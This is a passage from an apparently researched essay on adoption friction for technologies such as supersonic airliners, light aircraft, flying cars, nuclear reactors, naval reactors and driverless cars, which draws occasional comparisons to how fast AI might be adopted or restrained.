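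So the proposal favours Mach cutoff and does little for the X-59's approach. It would not allow a softened boom above the limit, regardless of how people responded to it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, does not expect to finish a standard for such booms until 2031. The rule would also not be enough to put an airliner into service, because the FAA must set noise limits for takeoff and landing, which it planned to propose later in 2026. The executive order requires the final standards by June 2027. A bill that the House of Representatives passed in March 2026, *H.R. 3410*, would require the takeoff and landing rule two months earlier. The 1973 ban remains in force until the FAA issues a final rule.

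### Why the ban was easy to enforce

A supersonic airliner was hard to hide. Only a few organisations in the world could build one, it needed a government certificate and a large airport, and air traffic controllers could follow it on radar. If it had flown at supersonic speed over land, everybody in a strip 80 km wide would have heard it. Because the FAA banned a speed, it did not have to measure the noise or decide how much was tolerable.

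Restrictions by a few governments were enough to limit supersonic travel. The makers needed sales around the world to recover their costs, so losing supersonic routes over the American interior damaged the whole business. Smaller countries could also block routes that crossed them. When British Airways began flying Concorde to Singapore in December 1977, Malaysia objected to the noise and the service stopped after three return flights. It resumed in 1979 and ended permanently in 1980.

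Even very limited adoption could also cause the harm, since one airline flying one route each day could disturb millions of people. Slow adoption would therefore have given almost no protection. People were protected by a rule adopted three years before Concorde carried its first paying passenger. Governments could act that early because the public had already heard sonic booms from military jets.

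Few airlines wanted the aircraft, so for decades few companies had much to gain from fighting the ban, which made it easier to keep. Many companies are eager to buy AI, so a government that tried to restrict it would face far more resistance. An AI model that a developer uses internally is also much harder to observe than an airliner, because outsiders can see the data centre but not what the model is doing there.

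The ban gave companies time to solve the noise problem but little reason to do so. A noise limit would have rewarded the first company to build a quiet aircraft, but the ban was a speed limit, which applied to quiet and loud aircraft alike. Much of the research was left to NASA, and more than half a century after the ban, the agency has yet to show how quiet its X-59 is.

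## Personal aircraft: light planes, helicopters and flying cars

Anyone who could afford a light aeroplane and pass the tests could fly one, and no government banned private flying as the United States banned supersonic flight over land. American factories were delivering more than 17,000 light aeroplanes a year by the late 1970s, but fewer than 1,000 by 1994. No single obstacle explains this fall, or why personal aircraft never became common.

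### What worked

In 1926 Henry Ford announced a prototype "flying flivver", a small aeroplane that newspapers hoped would do for flying what his Model T had done for driving. By 1930, according to a government official quoted in American Heritage, people expected that everybody would own a plane and that "aerial traffic cops would soon be busy handing out tickets". Manufacturers delivered 35,000 light aircraft in 1946, but federal money for training veterans accounted for much of the demand. Deliveries fell to about 2,300 in 1951, then grew, with interruptions, for more than 25 years.

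Helicopters also worked, and armed forces bought thousands of them while passenger services in cities struggled. New York Airways began scheduled passenger flights in 1953, and similar companies served Los Angeles and Chicago. The federal government subsidised all three until 1965. Two crashes in 1968 killed 44 people on Los Angeles Airways, which closed soon afterwards. In 1977 a New York Airways helicopter toppled over on the roof of Manhattan's Pan Am Building, killing four people there and a pedestrian on the street below. The company closed in 1979.

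Even flying cars worked. In 1950 the US government certified the Airphibian, an aeroplane that could leave its wings behind and drive away. In 1956 it certified the Aerocar, which towed its folded wings. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce the Aerocar if its inventor, Moulton Taylor, could collect 500 orders. He got about half that number, and only six were built.

### The collapse

The figures below come from GAMA, the manufacturers' trade association. They cover American-made aeroplanes for general aviation, which means all civil flying except the airlines. Most personal aircraft have piston engines, while turbine aircraft are mainly business jets and larger propeller planes.

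| Year | Piston | Turbine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 17,032 | 779 | 17,811 |
| 1980 | 10,756 | 1,104 | 11,860 |
| 1982 | 3,549 | 717 | 4,266 |
| 1986 | 1,123 | 372 | 1,495 |
| 1994 | 499 | 430 | 929 |
| 2000 | 1,913 | 903 | 2,816 |
| 2006 | 2,287 | 860 | 3,147 |
| 2010 | 746 | 588 | 1,334 |
| 2016 | 718 | 807 | 1,525 |

Piston deliveries fell by 97% between 1978 and 1994, and more than four fifths of that fall had happened by 1982. Flying declined much less. GAO's *General Aviation* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditing agency, found that hours flown fell by 22% between 1985 and 1994, and the number of private pilots by about 11% between 1984 and 1994. So people mostly kept flying but stopped buying new aircraft. Old ones were plentiful, since American factories had delivered about 134,000 aircraft during the 1970s and a light aircraft can last 30 years or more.

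### Lawsuits, recession and fuel

The light-aircraft industry blamed lawsuits for its decline. During the 1960s and 1970s American courts adopted strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not negligent. The industry's annual spending on claims and legal defence rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The three main makers of single-engine aircraft, Beech, Cessna and Piper, said in 1987 that liability cost them $70,000 to $100,000 per aircraft. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, and Piper was bankrupt by 1991.

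Critics quoted in Works in Progress' *Planes, claims and automobiles* (2022) point out that the cost per aircraft is misleading because most claims concern aircraft sold years earlier. Dividing the industry's total cost by that year's deliveries gives about $1,600 per aircraft in 1976 and $140,000 in 1986, a ninetyfold increase. But the total cost rose only about ninefold, and the rest of the increase came from a 90% fall in deliveries. If deliveries had stayed at their 1976 level, the cost in 1986 would have been about $13,600 per aircraft, a serious expense, though manufacturers could probably have survived it.

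The timing also doesn't fit lawsuits as the first cause of the collapse. According to a Justice Department working group, liability insurance was easy to get and falling in price from the late 1970s into the early 1980s. Premiums soared only in the mid-1980s, after most of the collapse had happened.

Recession and expensive fuel fit the dates better. Oil prices jumped in 1979, and the American economy went into recession in 1980 and again in 1981. Other expensive leisure goods also sold badly, with spending on private boats falling by 66% between 1979 and 1982 and shipments of recreational vehicles by 75% between 1978 and 1980. But oil prices had also soared in 1973–74, during another recession, and deliveries of piston-engined aircraft rose slightly between 1973 and 1974. Sales of boats and recreational vehicles also eventually returned to their old levels, while sales of light aircraft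 did not.

The stock of used aircraft helps explain this difference. In the 1970s, tax breaks made a new aircraft cost some business owners no more than a good used one. Congress then withdrew the tax breaks, raising the effective price of a new aircraft by about 10%. The average list price of a new single-engine aircraft also rose from about $25,000 in 1975 to $112,000 in 1990, more than doubling after inflation, while the aircraft themselves improved little. A buyer in 1985 could get much the same aircraft second-hand for a fraction of the price.

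The cost of getting government certification for a new design may well explain why manufacturers did not replace their existing models with better ones, but it cannot explain why sales of the existing models collapsed, since those were already certified.

### Skill, safety and places to land

Training, accidents, noise and the shortage of landing places did not suddenly get worse around 1980, so they do not explain the collapse well. They better explain why demand never grew large. Even in 1978, Americans bought more than 600 new cars for every new light aircraft.

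A private pilot's licence normally required at least 40 hours of flight time, a written test, a flight test and a medical certificate. To carry passengers, a pilot also had to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 1998 only 22% of private pilots were rated to fly on instruments alone, so most could not rely on getting home if the weather turned bad.

General aviation has become safer, but its death rate per mile is still about ten times that of cars, according to Works in Progress. In 2015 general aviation had a record low of 1.09 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours flown. At that rate, someone who flew for an hour every working day for 40 years would have about a one in ten chance of being in a fatal accident. Personal flying is riskier than this average, which includes corporate jets with professional crews. Pilot error causes more than two thirds of accidents,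 so a better engine or airframe would prevent only a minority of them.

People who already flew had enough places to land. The United States had more than 5,000 public airports for light aircraft, and in 1994 officials told GAO that access was sufficient in most areas where small airports relieved the big airline hubs. But an aeroplane that replaced the car would need somewhere to land near each home, office and shop, and residents were already pressing to close some small airports, partly because of noise.

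### Hall's argument and its critics

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, thinks these problems could have been solved. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* he argues that regulation and a growing fear of risk stopped a feasible technology. According to Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book, the energy available to each American grew by about 2% a year from the country's founding until the 1970s, then levelled off. Hall thinks this plateau held back every technology that needs a lot of energy, and he blames it mainly on the failure to switch to nuclear power. He says lawsuits then "strangled" the light-aircraft industry, while regulation made it too hard to experiment with anything better.

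Kit aircraft give Hall some support. The buyer of a kit does most of the assembly, which avoids the usual certification and makes the kit's maker harder to sue. Between 1989 and 1992, Americans registered more new single-engine aircraft built from kits than in factories, so liability and certification evidently put off some buyers. But American factories delivered only about 2,700 single-engine piston aircraft in those four years, so kits could outnumber them without reaching a mass market.

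Seliger's (2020) review of the book *Where Is My Flying Car?* gives a simpler explanation: flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and fails catastrophically. Energy use is the weakest of the three objections to ordinary light aircraft, because a four-seat Cessna flies roughly 15 miles on a gallon of fuel, similar to a large pickup truck. It is a much stronger objection to helicopters and other machines that take off vertically. Difficulty and danger are serious obstacles for all these aircraft.

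The economics writer Noah Smith adds in Asia Times that few people have much use for a flying car. Cars are cheaper and easier to park on short trips, and airliners serve the long ones. A flying car would be clearly faster at distances of about 150 to 500 miles, but few people travel that far often enough to justify owning one. Hall replies that new restaurants and resorts would open at suitable distances once enough people could fly to them. But as with the videophone, few people would buy the aircraft until those places existed, and nobody would build them until there were customers.

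The history of the car also counts against Hall's claim about lawsuits. Between 1920 and 1970, payouts for car accidents grew by 11,000% after inflation, about ten times as much as car sales. Cars spread anyway because they were useful enough for drivers to put up with the cost of insurance.

### The 1994 Act as a test

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against a manufacturer over accidents that happened more than 18 years after it delivered an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats. Each replacement part started a new 18-year period for that part. Before the act there was no time limit, and the average single-engine aircraft was about 28 years old.

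If liability had been the main obstacle, sales should have recovered strongly, and at first they seemed to. Cessna's chief executive, Russ Meyer, had promised that the company would restart production if the law improved, and it did in 1996. Piston deliveries nearly quadrupled between 1994 and 2000. One large manufacturer reported that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. GAMA's *Annual Industry Review* quotes Meyer's later remark that Congress had "literally brought the light aircraft industry back to life".

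But the increase from 499 to 1,913 aircraft restored only about 9% of the deliveries lost since 1978, and even at their later peak in 2006, piston deliveries had recovered just 11%. The average price of a new piston aircraft rose by a quarter after inflation between 1994 and 1999, partly because manufacturers were selling more advanced models. The number of private pilots fell another 13% between 1994 and 1998. Piston deliveries then fell by two thirds between 2006 and 2010, during and after the financial crisis, although the Act was still in force.

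This is good evidence that liability for old aircraft was a real obstacle but not the main one. It is not a clean test, because the economy was booming in the late 1990s and some of the recovery would probably have happened anyway. The Act also left manufacturers liable during an aircraft's first 18 years.

It is much weaker evidence on the wider dispute between Hall and his critics, because both sides would expect a small recovery. Hall can say that one reform was never going to be enough while certification and a risk-averse culture remained, and his critics can say that most people did not want to fly an aeroplane or could not do so safely.

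### The light-sport rules

In 2004 the FAA relaxed several rules together, which provides a better test. It created a category of light-sport aircraft, mostly small two-seaters. Makers could declare that these aircraft met an industry standard instead of putting them through full certification. Pilots needed only 20 hours of training, and a driving licence could replace the medical certificate.

By 2015 the United States had about 2,400 active factory-built light-sport aircraft, around 1% of the general aviation fleet. Cessna delivered 168 of its light-sport model, the SkyCatcher, in 2011, 19 in 2012 and none after. The light-sport category eased both certification and training, so its low uptake counts against Hall's argument more than the 1994 Act does. He could fairly answer that a weight limit of 1,320 pounds kept most of these aircraft too small to be very useful for travel.

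In 2025 the FAA replaced that weight limit with a limit on stalling speed, the speed below which the wings can no longer hold the aircraft up. Manufacturers can now use the simpler process for larger and faster aircraft, including four-seat aeroplanes. Pilots with the 20-hour licence can fly many existing four-seaters but may still carry only one passenger. The rules for new aircraft took effect only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect on sales. Manufacturers worldwide delivered only 1,782 piston aeroplanes in 2025, according to GAMA, about a tenth of what American factories alone delivered in 1978.

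### Electric air taxis

Electric air taxis, which the industry calls eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing), are an attempt to avoid several obstacles at once. They don't need a runway because they take off vertically, and their passengers don't need a pilot's licence.

By 1 December 2026 the FAA had not certified any eVTOL, and nobody had bought a ticket for an air taxi ride that year, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) in the trade publication AIN. Uber's air taxi division had expected to start in 2023. Joby Aviation, which bought the division, aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and then 2026. Joby and Archer are now targeting 2027 (AIN, *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027*, 2026).

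In June 2025 President Trump ordered a federal pilot programme that lets companies fly real missions before their aircraft are certified. Its eight projects cover 28 states. On the first mission, in July 2026, two electric aircraft relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Virginia to Baltimore. They used runways like any other aeroplane, so the flight showed little about air taxis. Joby can carry paying passengers under the programme only once FAA test pilots start flying its aircraft for certification. Joby expects those pilots to begin training in the first half of 2027, and the test flights typically take six to 18 months.

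Some of this delay comes from unfinished engineering rather than adoption friction. Archer's aircraft has not yet switched from hovering to forward flight on its wings with a pilot on board.

The Chinese company EHang is a clearer case of friction. Its pilotless two-seat aircraft has made nearly 100,000 flights and holds all four main Chinese certificates, including those for its design and for commercial operation. Yet in August 2026 the company still could not sell tickets to the public, according to *Commercial Approval Delayed, EHang Withdraws Full-Year Revenue Guidance* (Wu, 2026), an article in China's *National Business Daily*. EHang's chief executive said that approval in Hefei had been delayed because regulators became more cautious after a serious accident in June. The accident involved a piloted light aircraft with no direct connection to EHang. The chief executive has an interest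 in blaming regulators, but his account weakens Smith's argument that China's slow progress with flying cars reflects a lack of demand.

### Many small obstacles

A 1990 engineering paper, *Back to the Future of Personal Aviation*, set a goal of 100,000 aircraft sales a year, about 100 times the level at the time. It listed seven requirements: price, liability, performance, control, convenience, safety and environmental impact. If each unmet requirement independently ruled out half of all potential buyers, only one in 128 would buy an aircraft. Fully meeting one requirement would double sales, but more than 98% of potential buyers would still not buy. Fully meeting four would raise the share of buyers to one in eight.

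Real obstacles are not independent or equal in size, but the pattern resembles what happened after 1994, when sales multiplied but the market stayed tiny. It also explains why people have argued over the cause for so long. Each side can point to an obstacle that did deter buyers, and removing any one of them would have produced some growth.

Friction of this kind is more durable than a ban, which a government can repeal, or a habit, which a lockdown can break. It is most likely to end when an invention removes several obstacles at once. An aircraft that reliably flew itself would remove the training and most of the pilot error, and would probably make insurance cheaper. Whether a long list of obstacles slows AI likewise depends partly on how many of them would disappear together if models became cheaper and more reliable.

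## Nuclear reactors, and the same machines in military hands

Civil nuclear power, unlike personal aircraft, became a large industry before its growth stalled. A reactor first supplied a grid in 1954, in the Soviet Union, and more than 400 power reactors now operate worldwide, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future*. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) cites an international study from the 1970s that projected 913 to 1,722 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000 (one gigawatt is about the output of one large reactor). Even in 2015, the world had only 383 gigawatts.

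### How the growth stopped

Construction starts on reactor capacity rose until about 1970 and peaked in 1976. Because reactors take years to finish, the capacity entering service did not peak until 1985.

In the United States, opposition to nuclear power is about as old as the industry. By 1964 local protesters had stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Campaigns like theirs grew into national organisations. These never persuaded Congress to ban nuclear power, but the safety rules kept changing. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the regulator had to study environmental effects much more thoroughly, and licensing stopped for two years. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended licensing again, then issued hundreds of new requirements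 that applied even to half-built plants.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger's case study of nuclear power, reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. American utilities have completed only two reactors begun after 1978. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and they started up in 2023 and 2024.

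Delay is expensive in itself, because a utility pays interest for years before it can sell any electricity. If it spends evenly over *T* years and borrows at an interest rate *r*, its total bill, as a multiple of the construction cost, is

(e^(*rT*) − 1) / (*rT*)

At 10% interest this comes to 1.30 for a five-year project and 1.93 for a twelve-year one. The seven extra years raise the total cost by nearly half, even if the work itself costs no more.

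France expanded nuclear power, while Germany and Italy abandoned it. France's government responded to the 1973 oil crisis with a building programme that it announced without a parliamentary debate, and the country now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. German builders started no new reactors after 1982. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government decided to close the existing ones, and the last shut in April 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and all four of the country's plants had closed by 1990.

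### The AI Impacts case studies

For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. The group wants to learn when such concerns can outweigh a large incentive, since this bears on whether people might hold back from dangerous AI.

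Heninger tried to estimate what the United States gave up. He thought that under different regulation nuclear power could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal. The country generates about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year (4 billion × 0.2 × $20). It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Gas is increasingly the fairer comparison, because between 2010 and 2022 coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% while gas's share rose from 24% to 40%.

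His colleague Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), though he warned that it sounds more confident than he is. The lesson he most expects to carry over to AI is that social norms, when backed by enforceable rules, can hold back technologies worth billions of dollars. A company that broke the safety rules to build a reactor would lose far more than the fine, because almost everybody would see it as villainous.

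Korzekwa also argues that regulators face lopsided incentives. If the NRC approves a reactor that later melts down, people will blame the NRC. If it refuses a safe one, a coal plant may run instead, and nobody can trace particular deaths from its smoke to the refusal. This gives officials good reason to ask for another safeguard and little reason to consider its cost.

Korzekwa's main doubt is whether the temptation for anyone able to act was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The value to society in his cases ranged from hundreds of billions of dollars to trillions, but a utility, for example, cannot charge people for the cleaner air they breathe. This seriously limits the comparison with AI, because AI developers can charge for much of what their models do, and Korzekwa expects AI's value to be easier to capture.

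The project's other two cases have the same weakness to some degree. One is geoengineering, here meaning releasing particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts put its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefits at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small outdoor experiments. The other is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethical objections delayed the first one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

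### The learning curve

Korzekwa's third lesson is that less building meant less learning, which kept costs high. Many products get cheaper in a fairly regular way as manufacturers make more of them. If *x* is the total amount built so far and *b* is a constant, the usual model of the cost *C* of the next unit is

*C*(*x*) = *C*(1) × *x*^(−*b*)

Each doubling of the total multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls with each doubling, so it equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). At a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 today will cost $80 after the total doubles and $64 after it doubles again.

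Lang calculated learning rates for reactors in seven countries, using construction costs without interest. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time the world's nuclear capacity doubles. For American reactors it was 23% until the late 1960s and −94% afterwards, meaning that each doubling then raised the cost by 94%. Lang estimates that if the early rate had continued, an American reactor in 2015 would have cost $349 per kilowatt of capacity instead of $3,881.

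That projection is hard to believe because it is about half the lowest price Heninger gives for a natural gas plant, which is much simpler to build. The early trend is also weak evidence about later reactors. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) point out in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* that the trend rests on demonstration reactors, mostly far smaller than modern ones, and on a group of plants from 1964 to 1967 that manufacturers sold at fixed prices. The manufacturers lost heavily on those contracts.

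The timing also counts against part of Korzekwa's account. American costs began rising in the late 1960s, but construction starts worldwide kept growing until the mid-1970s, so a lack of construction cannot have started the rise. Building the same design repeatedly did not reliably lower costs either. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the four standard designs that American utilities built most often. Costs rose for all four as builders gained experience, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

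The lack of new construction probably explains some of the later trouble. When work began at Vogtle, few American managers or welders had built a reactor from the start, and suppliers had also lost much of their experience.

### How much of the rise was due to regulation

Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, argues that regulation was a leading cause. He points to two jumps in American costs, each after a major change in the rules. Reactors finished after the Calvert Cliffs ruling took more than two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25% more. Reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it.

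Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs, but they argue the industry was already in trouble. Utilities had made 40% of their cancellations before the accident. Regulation may still have been a cause, because the rules had been tightening since the start of the decade. But growth in electricity demand had also slowed after 1973, so utilities no longer needed all the reactors they had ordered when they expected a boom.

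In the most detailed breakdown, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, rather than from the reactor and its materials. Labour productivity also fell five to six times as fast as in American construction generally. One set of interviews found that workers were idle or unproductive for 75% of scheduled hours, mainly because tools and materials were missing or crews were in each other's way.

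They then studied one component, the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Complying with safety rules on site directly caused about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017. The rest came from redesign and falling productivity that had no direct link to the rules. Safety requirements probably influenced some of that too, so 30% looks like a minimum. However, the direct cost of this building was only 3–4% of the total cost of a plant in the 1970s and 1980s, so the figure is weak evidence about whole plants.

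Some builders coped with the same rules much better than others. The second reactor at St Lucie in Florida was under construction during the Three Mile Island accident, but its owner finished it in six years at $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Other reactors of that period cost several times as much.

Experience abroad suggests that stable rules may matter as much as lenient ones. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that China's construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and then stayed roughly level. The paper credits steady regulation, cheap state finance and the replacement of imported parts with Chinese ones. South Korea, where a single company designs, builds and runs the reactors, also reports falling costs, but no independent auditor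 has checked its figures.

Regulation was therefore probably a major cause of the rise in American construction costs, and much of its effect came from rules that changed during construction. But the evidence doesn't support Korzekwa's summary that safety oversight multiplied those costs by ten, which attributes almost the entire rise to regulation.

### Military adoption

Armed forces adopted the same kinds of machine much faster. The US Navy commissioned the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, in September 1954. The F-100, the US Air Force's first supersonic fighter, entered service the same month.

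| Machine | Military use | Civil use |
|---|---|---|
| Ship reactor | *Nautilus* commissioned in 1954; 273 reactor plants operated by the US Navy over 75 years | Four cargo ships worldwide, the first in 1962 |
| Supersonic jet | F-100 in service from 1954; about 2,300 built | Concorde in service from 1976; 14 flown by airlines |
| Helicopter | Bell UH-1 in service from 1959; more than 16,000 built, mostly for armed forces | Scheduled passenger flights in New York, 1953–1979 |

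The Navy had four nuclear submarines in service within ten years of starting its reactor programme, according to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains its ships. By December 2024 it was running 97 reactors (Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025), about as many as all American power companies combined.

Merchant shipping did not follow. The US government built the NS *Savannah*, a passenger and cargo ship, as a demonstration. It cost $46.9 million, including $28.3 million for the reactor and its fuel, according to *The World's First Nuclear Merchant Ship* (Konrad, 2010). The ship made its maiden voyage in August 1962 and left service in 1970. The technology worked, and the power plant was available well over 90% of the time, according to the American Nuclear Society's *What Next for SAVANNAH?*.

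The trouble was money. Atomic Insights' *Why Did The NS Savannah Fail?* reports that *Savannah* needed about $2 million a year more in subsidy than a similar oil-fired ship, partly because it was poorly designed for carrying cargo. In five years of commercial service it saved 29 million gallons of fuel oil, or roughly 104,000 tonnes. At the 1972 price of about $20 a tonne, this was worth $2.1 million, little more than one year's extra subsidy. At 1974 prices, which were four times as high, the ship would have saved a further $1.25 million a year, still less than the extra subsidy it needed.

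Three other countries each tried one nuclear cargo ship. Germany's *Otto Hahn* ran on nuclear power for nine years and the Soviet *Sevmorput* worked for more than twenty. Japan's *Mutsu* leaked radiation on a trial in 1974, and fishermen kept it out of its home port for nearly two months, according to Flexport's *Nuclear Powered Cargo Ships*. American nuclear warships, by contrast, can visit more than 150 foreign ports.

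### Why armed forces moved faster

A navy that wants a reactor needs far fewer people to agree than a shipping company or a utility does. The government paid for *Nautilus* and was its only customer, so nobody had to find buyers or show a profit. A shipping company had to compete with owners who burned cheap oil, and a utility had to recover its costs from its customers.

The Navy also set its own safety rules. One organisation, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, has "cradle-to-grave responsibility" for the fleet's reactors, according to the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, and it does not need an NRC licence to run them. Local residents had no public hearing at which to oppose *Nautilus*, and a court could not easily stop its construction.

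Armed forces bear little outside liability, and they accept losses that would close an airline. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1950, American service members have generally been unable to sue the government for service-related injuries. Concorde was grounded after one crash, but the US Air Force kept flying the F-100 even though it lost nearly 900 of them in accidents that killed more than 300 pilots.

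Finally, the Navy feared a foreign rival, while American utilities had no similar reason to fear utilities abroad. The Soviet Union's first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1958, and if the Navy had waited for cheaper reactors, it would have risked letting the Soviets get ahead.

Reactors could be adopted quickly and still run safely. The US Navy reports more than 7,600 reactor-years with no harm to public health or the environment, which is consistent with the strict discipline of a programme that answered for its own mistakes. The Soviet navy was equally free of outside rules but did much worse. It rushed the submarine K-19 into service, and in 1961 a reactor lost its coolant and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. Neither navy gained extra time from slow adoption, so safety depended mostly on the organisation running the reactors.

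### Military technologies that stalled

Another explanation is that these machines were more useful to armed forces than to civilians. A conventional submarine had to come up regularly for air to run its engines, while *Nautilus* could stay under for weeks. For a merchant ship, a reactor mainly saved fuel. If usefulness explains the whole difference in adoption, the military's freedom from ordinary obstacles may have mattered little.

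The nuclear-powered aircraft seems to support this view, but it is a poor test of friction because it never worked. The US Air Force began work on a nuclear bomber in 1946. It was the only buyer, worked under its own safety rules and feared a rival. A modified B-36 bomber flew 47 times with a working reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the aircraft. Shielding the crew required many tonnes of material, and long-range missiles and mid-air refuelling offered easier ways to reach the same targets. President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion.

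Nuclear-powered cruisers are a better example, because they worked. The US Navy commissioned nine between 1961 and 1980, under the same programme that ran its submarines' reactors. They could cross oceans without refuelling, but they cost much more than oil-fired warships that did nearly the same job. Even during the Cold War, most of the Navy's surface warships burned oil, and the last nuclear cruisers retired in 1999. Military backing was not enough to spread a working reactor when a cheaper substitute was nearly as good.

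Usefulness cannot be the whole explanation either, because some civil programmes with a similar structure also moved fast. In France, one state-owned utility ordered the reactors with the government's backing. The Soviet Union put a nuclear icebreaker, the *Lenin*, into service in 1959 and built several more, because running out of fuel in the Arctic is dangerous. Both buyers, like the US Navy, could pay for the machine, had a strong reason to want it and faced few people able to block it. Neither needed an arms race. An AI company that uses its own models is in the same position.

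### Rivalry over weapons and power stations

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explain why nuclear power had no equivalent of the nuclear arms race. A country that runs its power stations carelessly mostly endangers its own people, so it gains little by being less careful than its neighbours, and its citizens have good reason to object. They expect accidents with ordinary AI products to also harm mostly the country that allows them, so they see no clear reason for countries to race into careless adoption. Naval reactors limit the analogy. They used the same physics as power stations, but governments competed to adopt them because they drove warships.

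Rivalry can also affect civil technology later. China invested a record 161 billion yuan in nuclear construction in 2025 and should overtake the United States as the largest nuclear generator before 2030, according to Caixin's *China's Nuclear Power Investment Hits Record in 2025* (2026). The Trump administration has made faster reactor approvals a high priority, and the Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends that the NRC drop its mandatory hearings. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that supporters of expansion are using a supposed AI race with China to justify looser safety limits for power stations. The institute opposes the expansion and so has a reason to stress this motive, but if it is even partly right, demand for AI is helping to remove obstacles that have held back American reactors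 for about fifty years.

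## Driverless cars: an AI system held back by safety rules

Driverless cars are AI systems, and in many places they need a government's permission to operate, as civil nuclear reactors do. Their operators can lose that permission. Driverless cars have carried the public for six years, long enough to show how regulators and companies handle an AI system that can kill a passer-by.

### From the desert to paid rides

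In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon University minivan steered itself for 98% of a journey from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle drove itself fastest over a 142-mile desert course. The best vehicle travelled about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race the next year, and Google later hired several of the engineers for the driverless car project it started in 2009. In 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years.

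The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. By late 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

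That is still far below the company's own forecast. In 2018 Waymo agreed to buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars within about four years and said they could provide a million rides a day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 cars in November 2026. It was giving roughly 71,000 rides a day then, about 7% of the forecast. Waymo says it drives over four million miles a week, about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

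### Unreliability and friction

Most of the delay before 2020 came from the technology rather than from adoption friction. The cars could not yet drive safely without a person ready to take over, so they could not have gone into service even with an eager public and a permissive government.

After 2020 the causes of delay are harder to separate, because a driverless car can work in one place and not in another. A car that copes with dry suburban streets in Phoenix may not be able to handle fog, snow or a freeway. Time spent waiting for permission to carry passengers on streets where the car already drives well counts as friction, while time spent teaching the car to recognise a closed lane counts as engineering.

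Permits are the most visible obstacle. In California, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles for a deployment permit. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that new rules require 50,000 miles of testing at each stage, which Waymo's fleet now covers in about two hours. To carry passengers, a company then needs approval from a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which treats free pilot rides and paid rides as separate stages, according to its approval letter to Waymo (CPUC, 2026). According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, but only Waymo had a permit for a fully driverless service.

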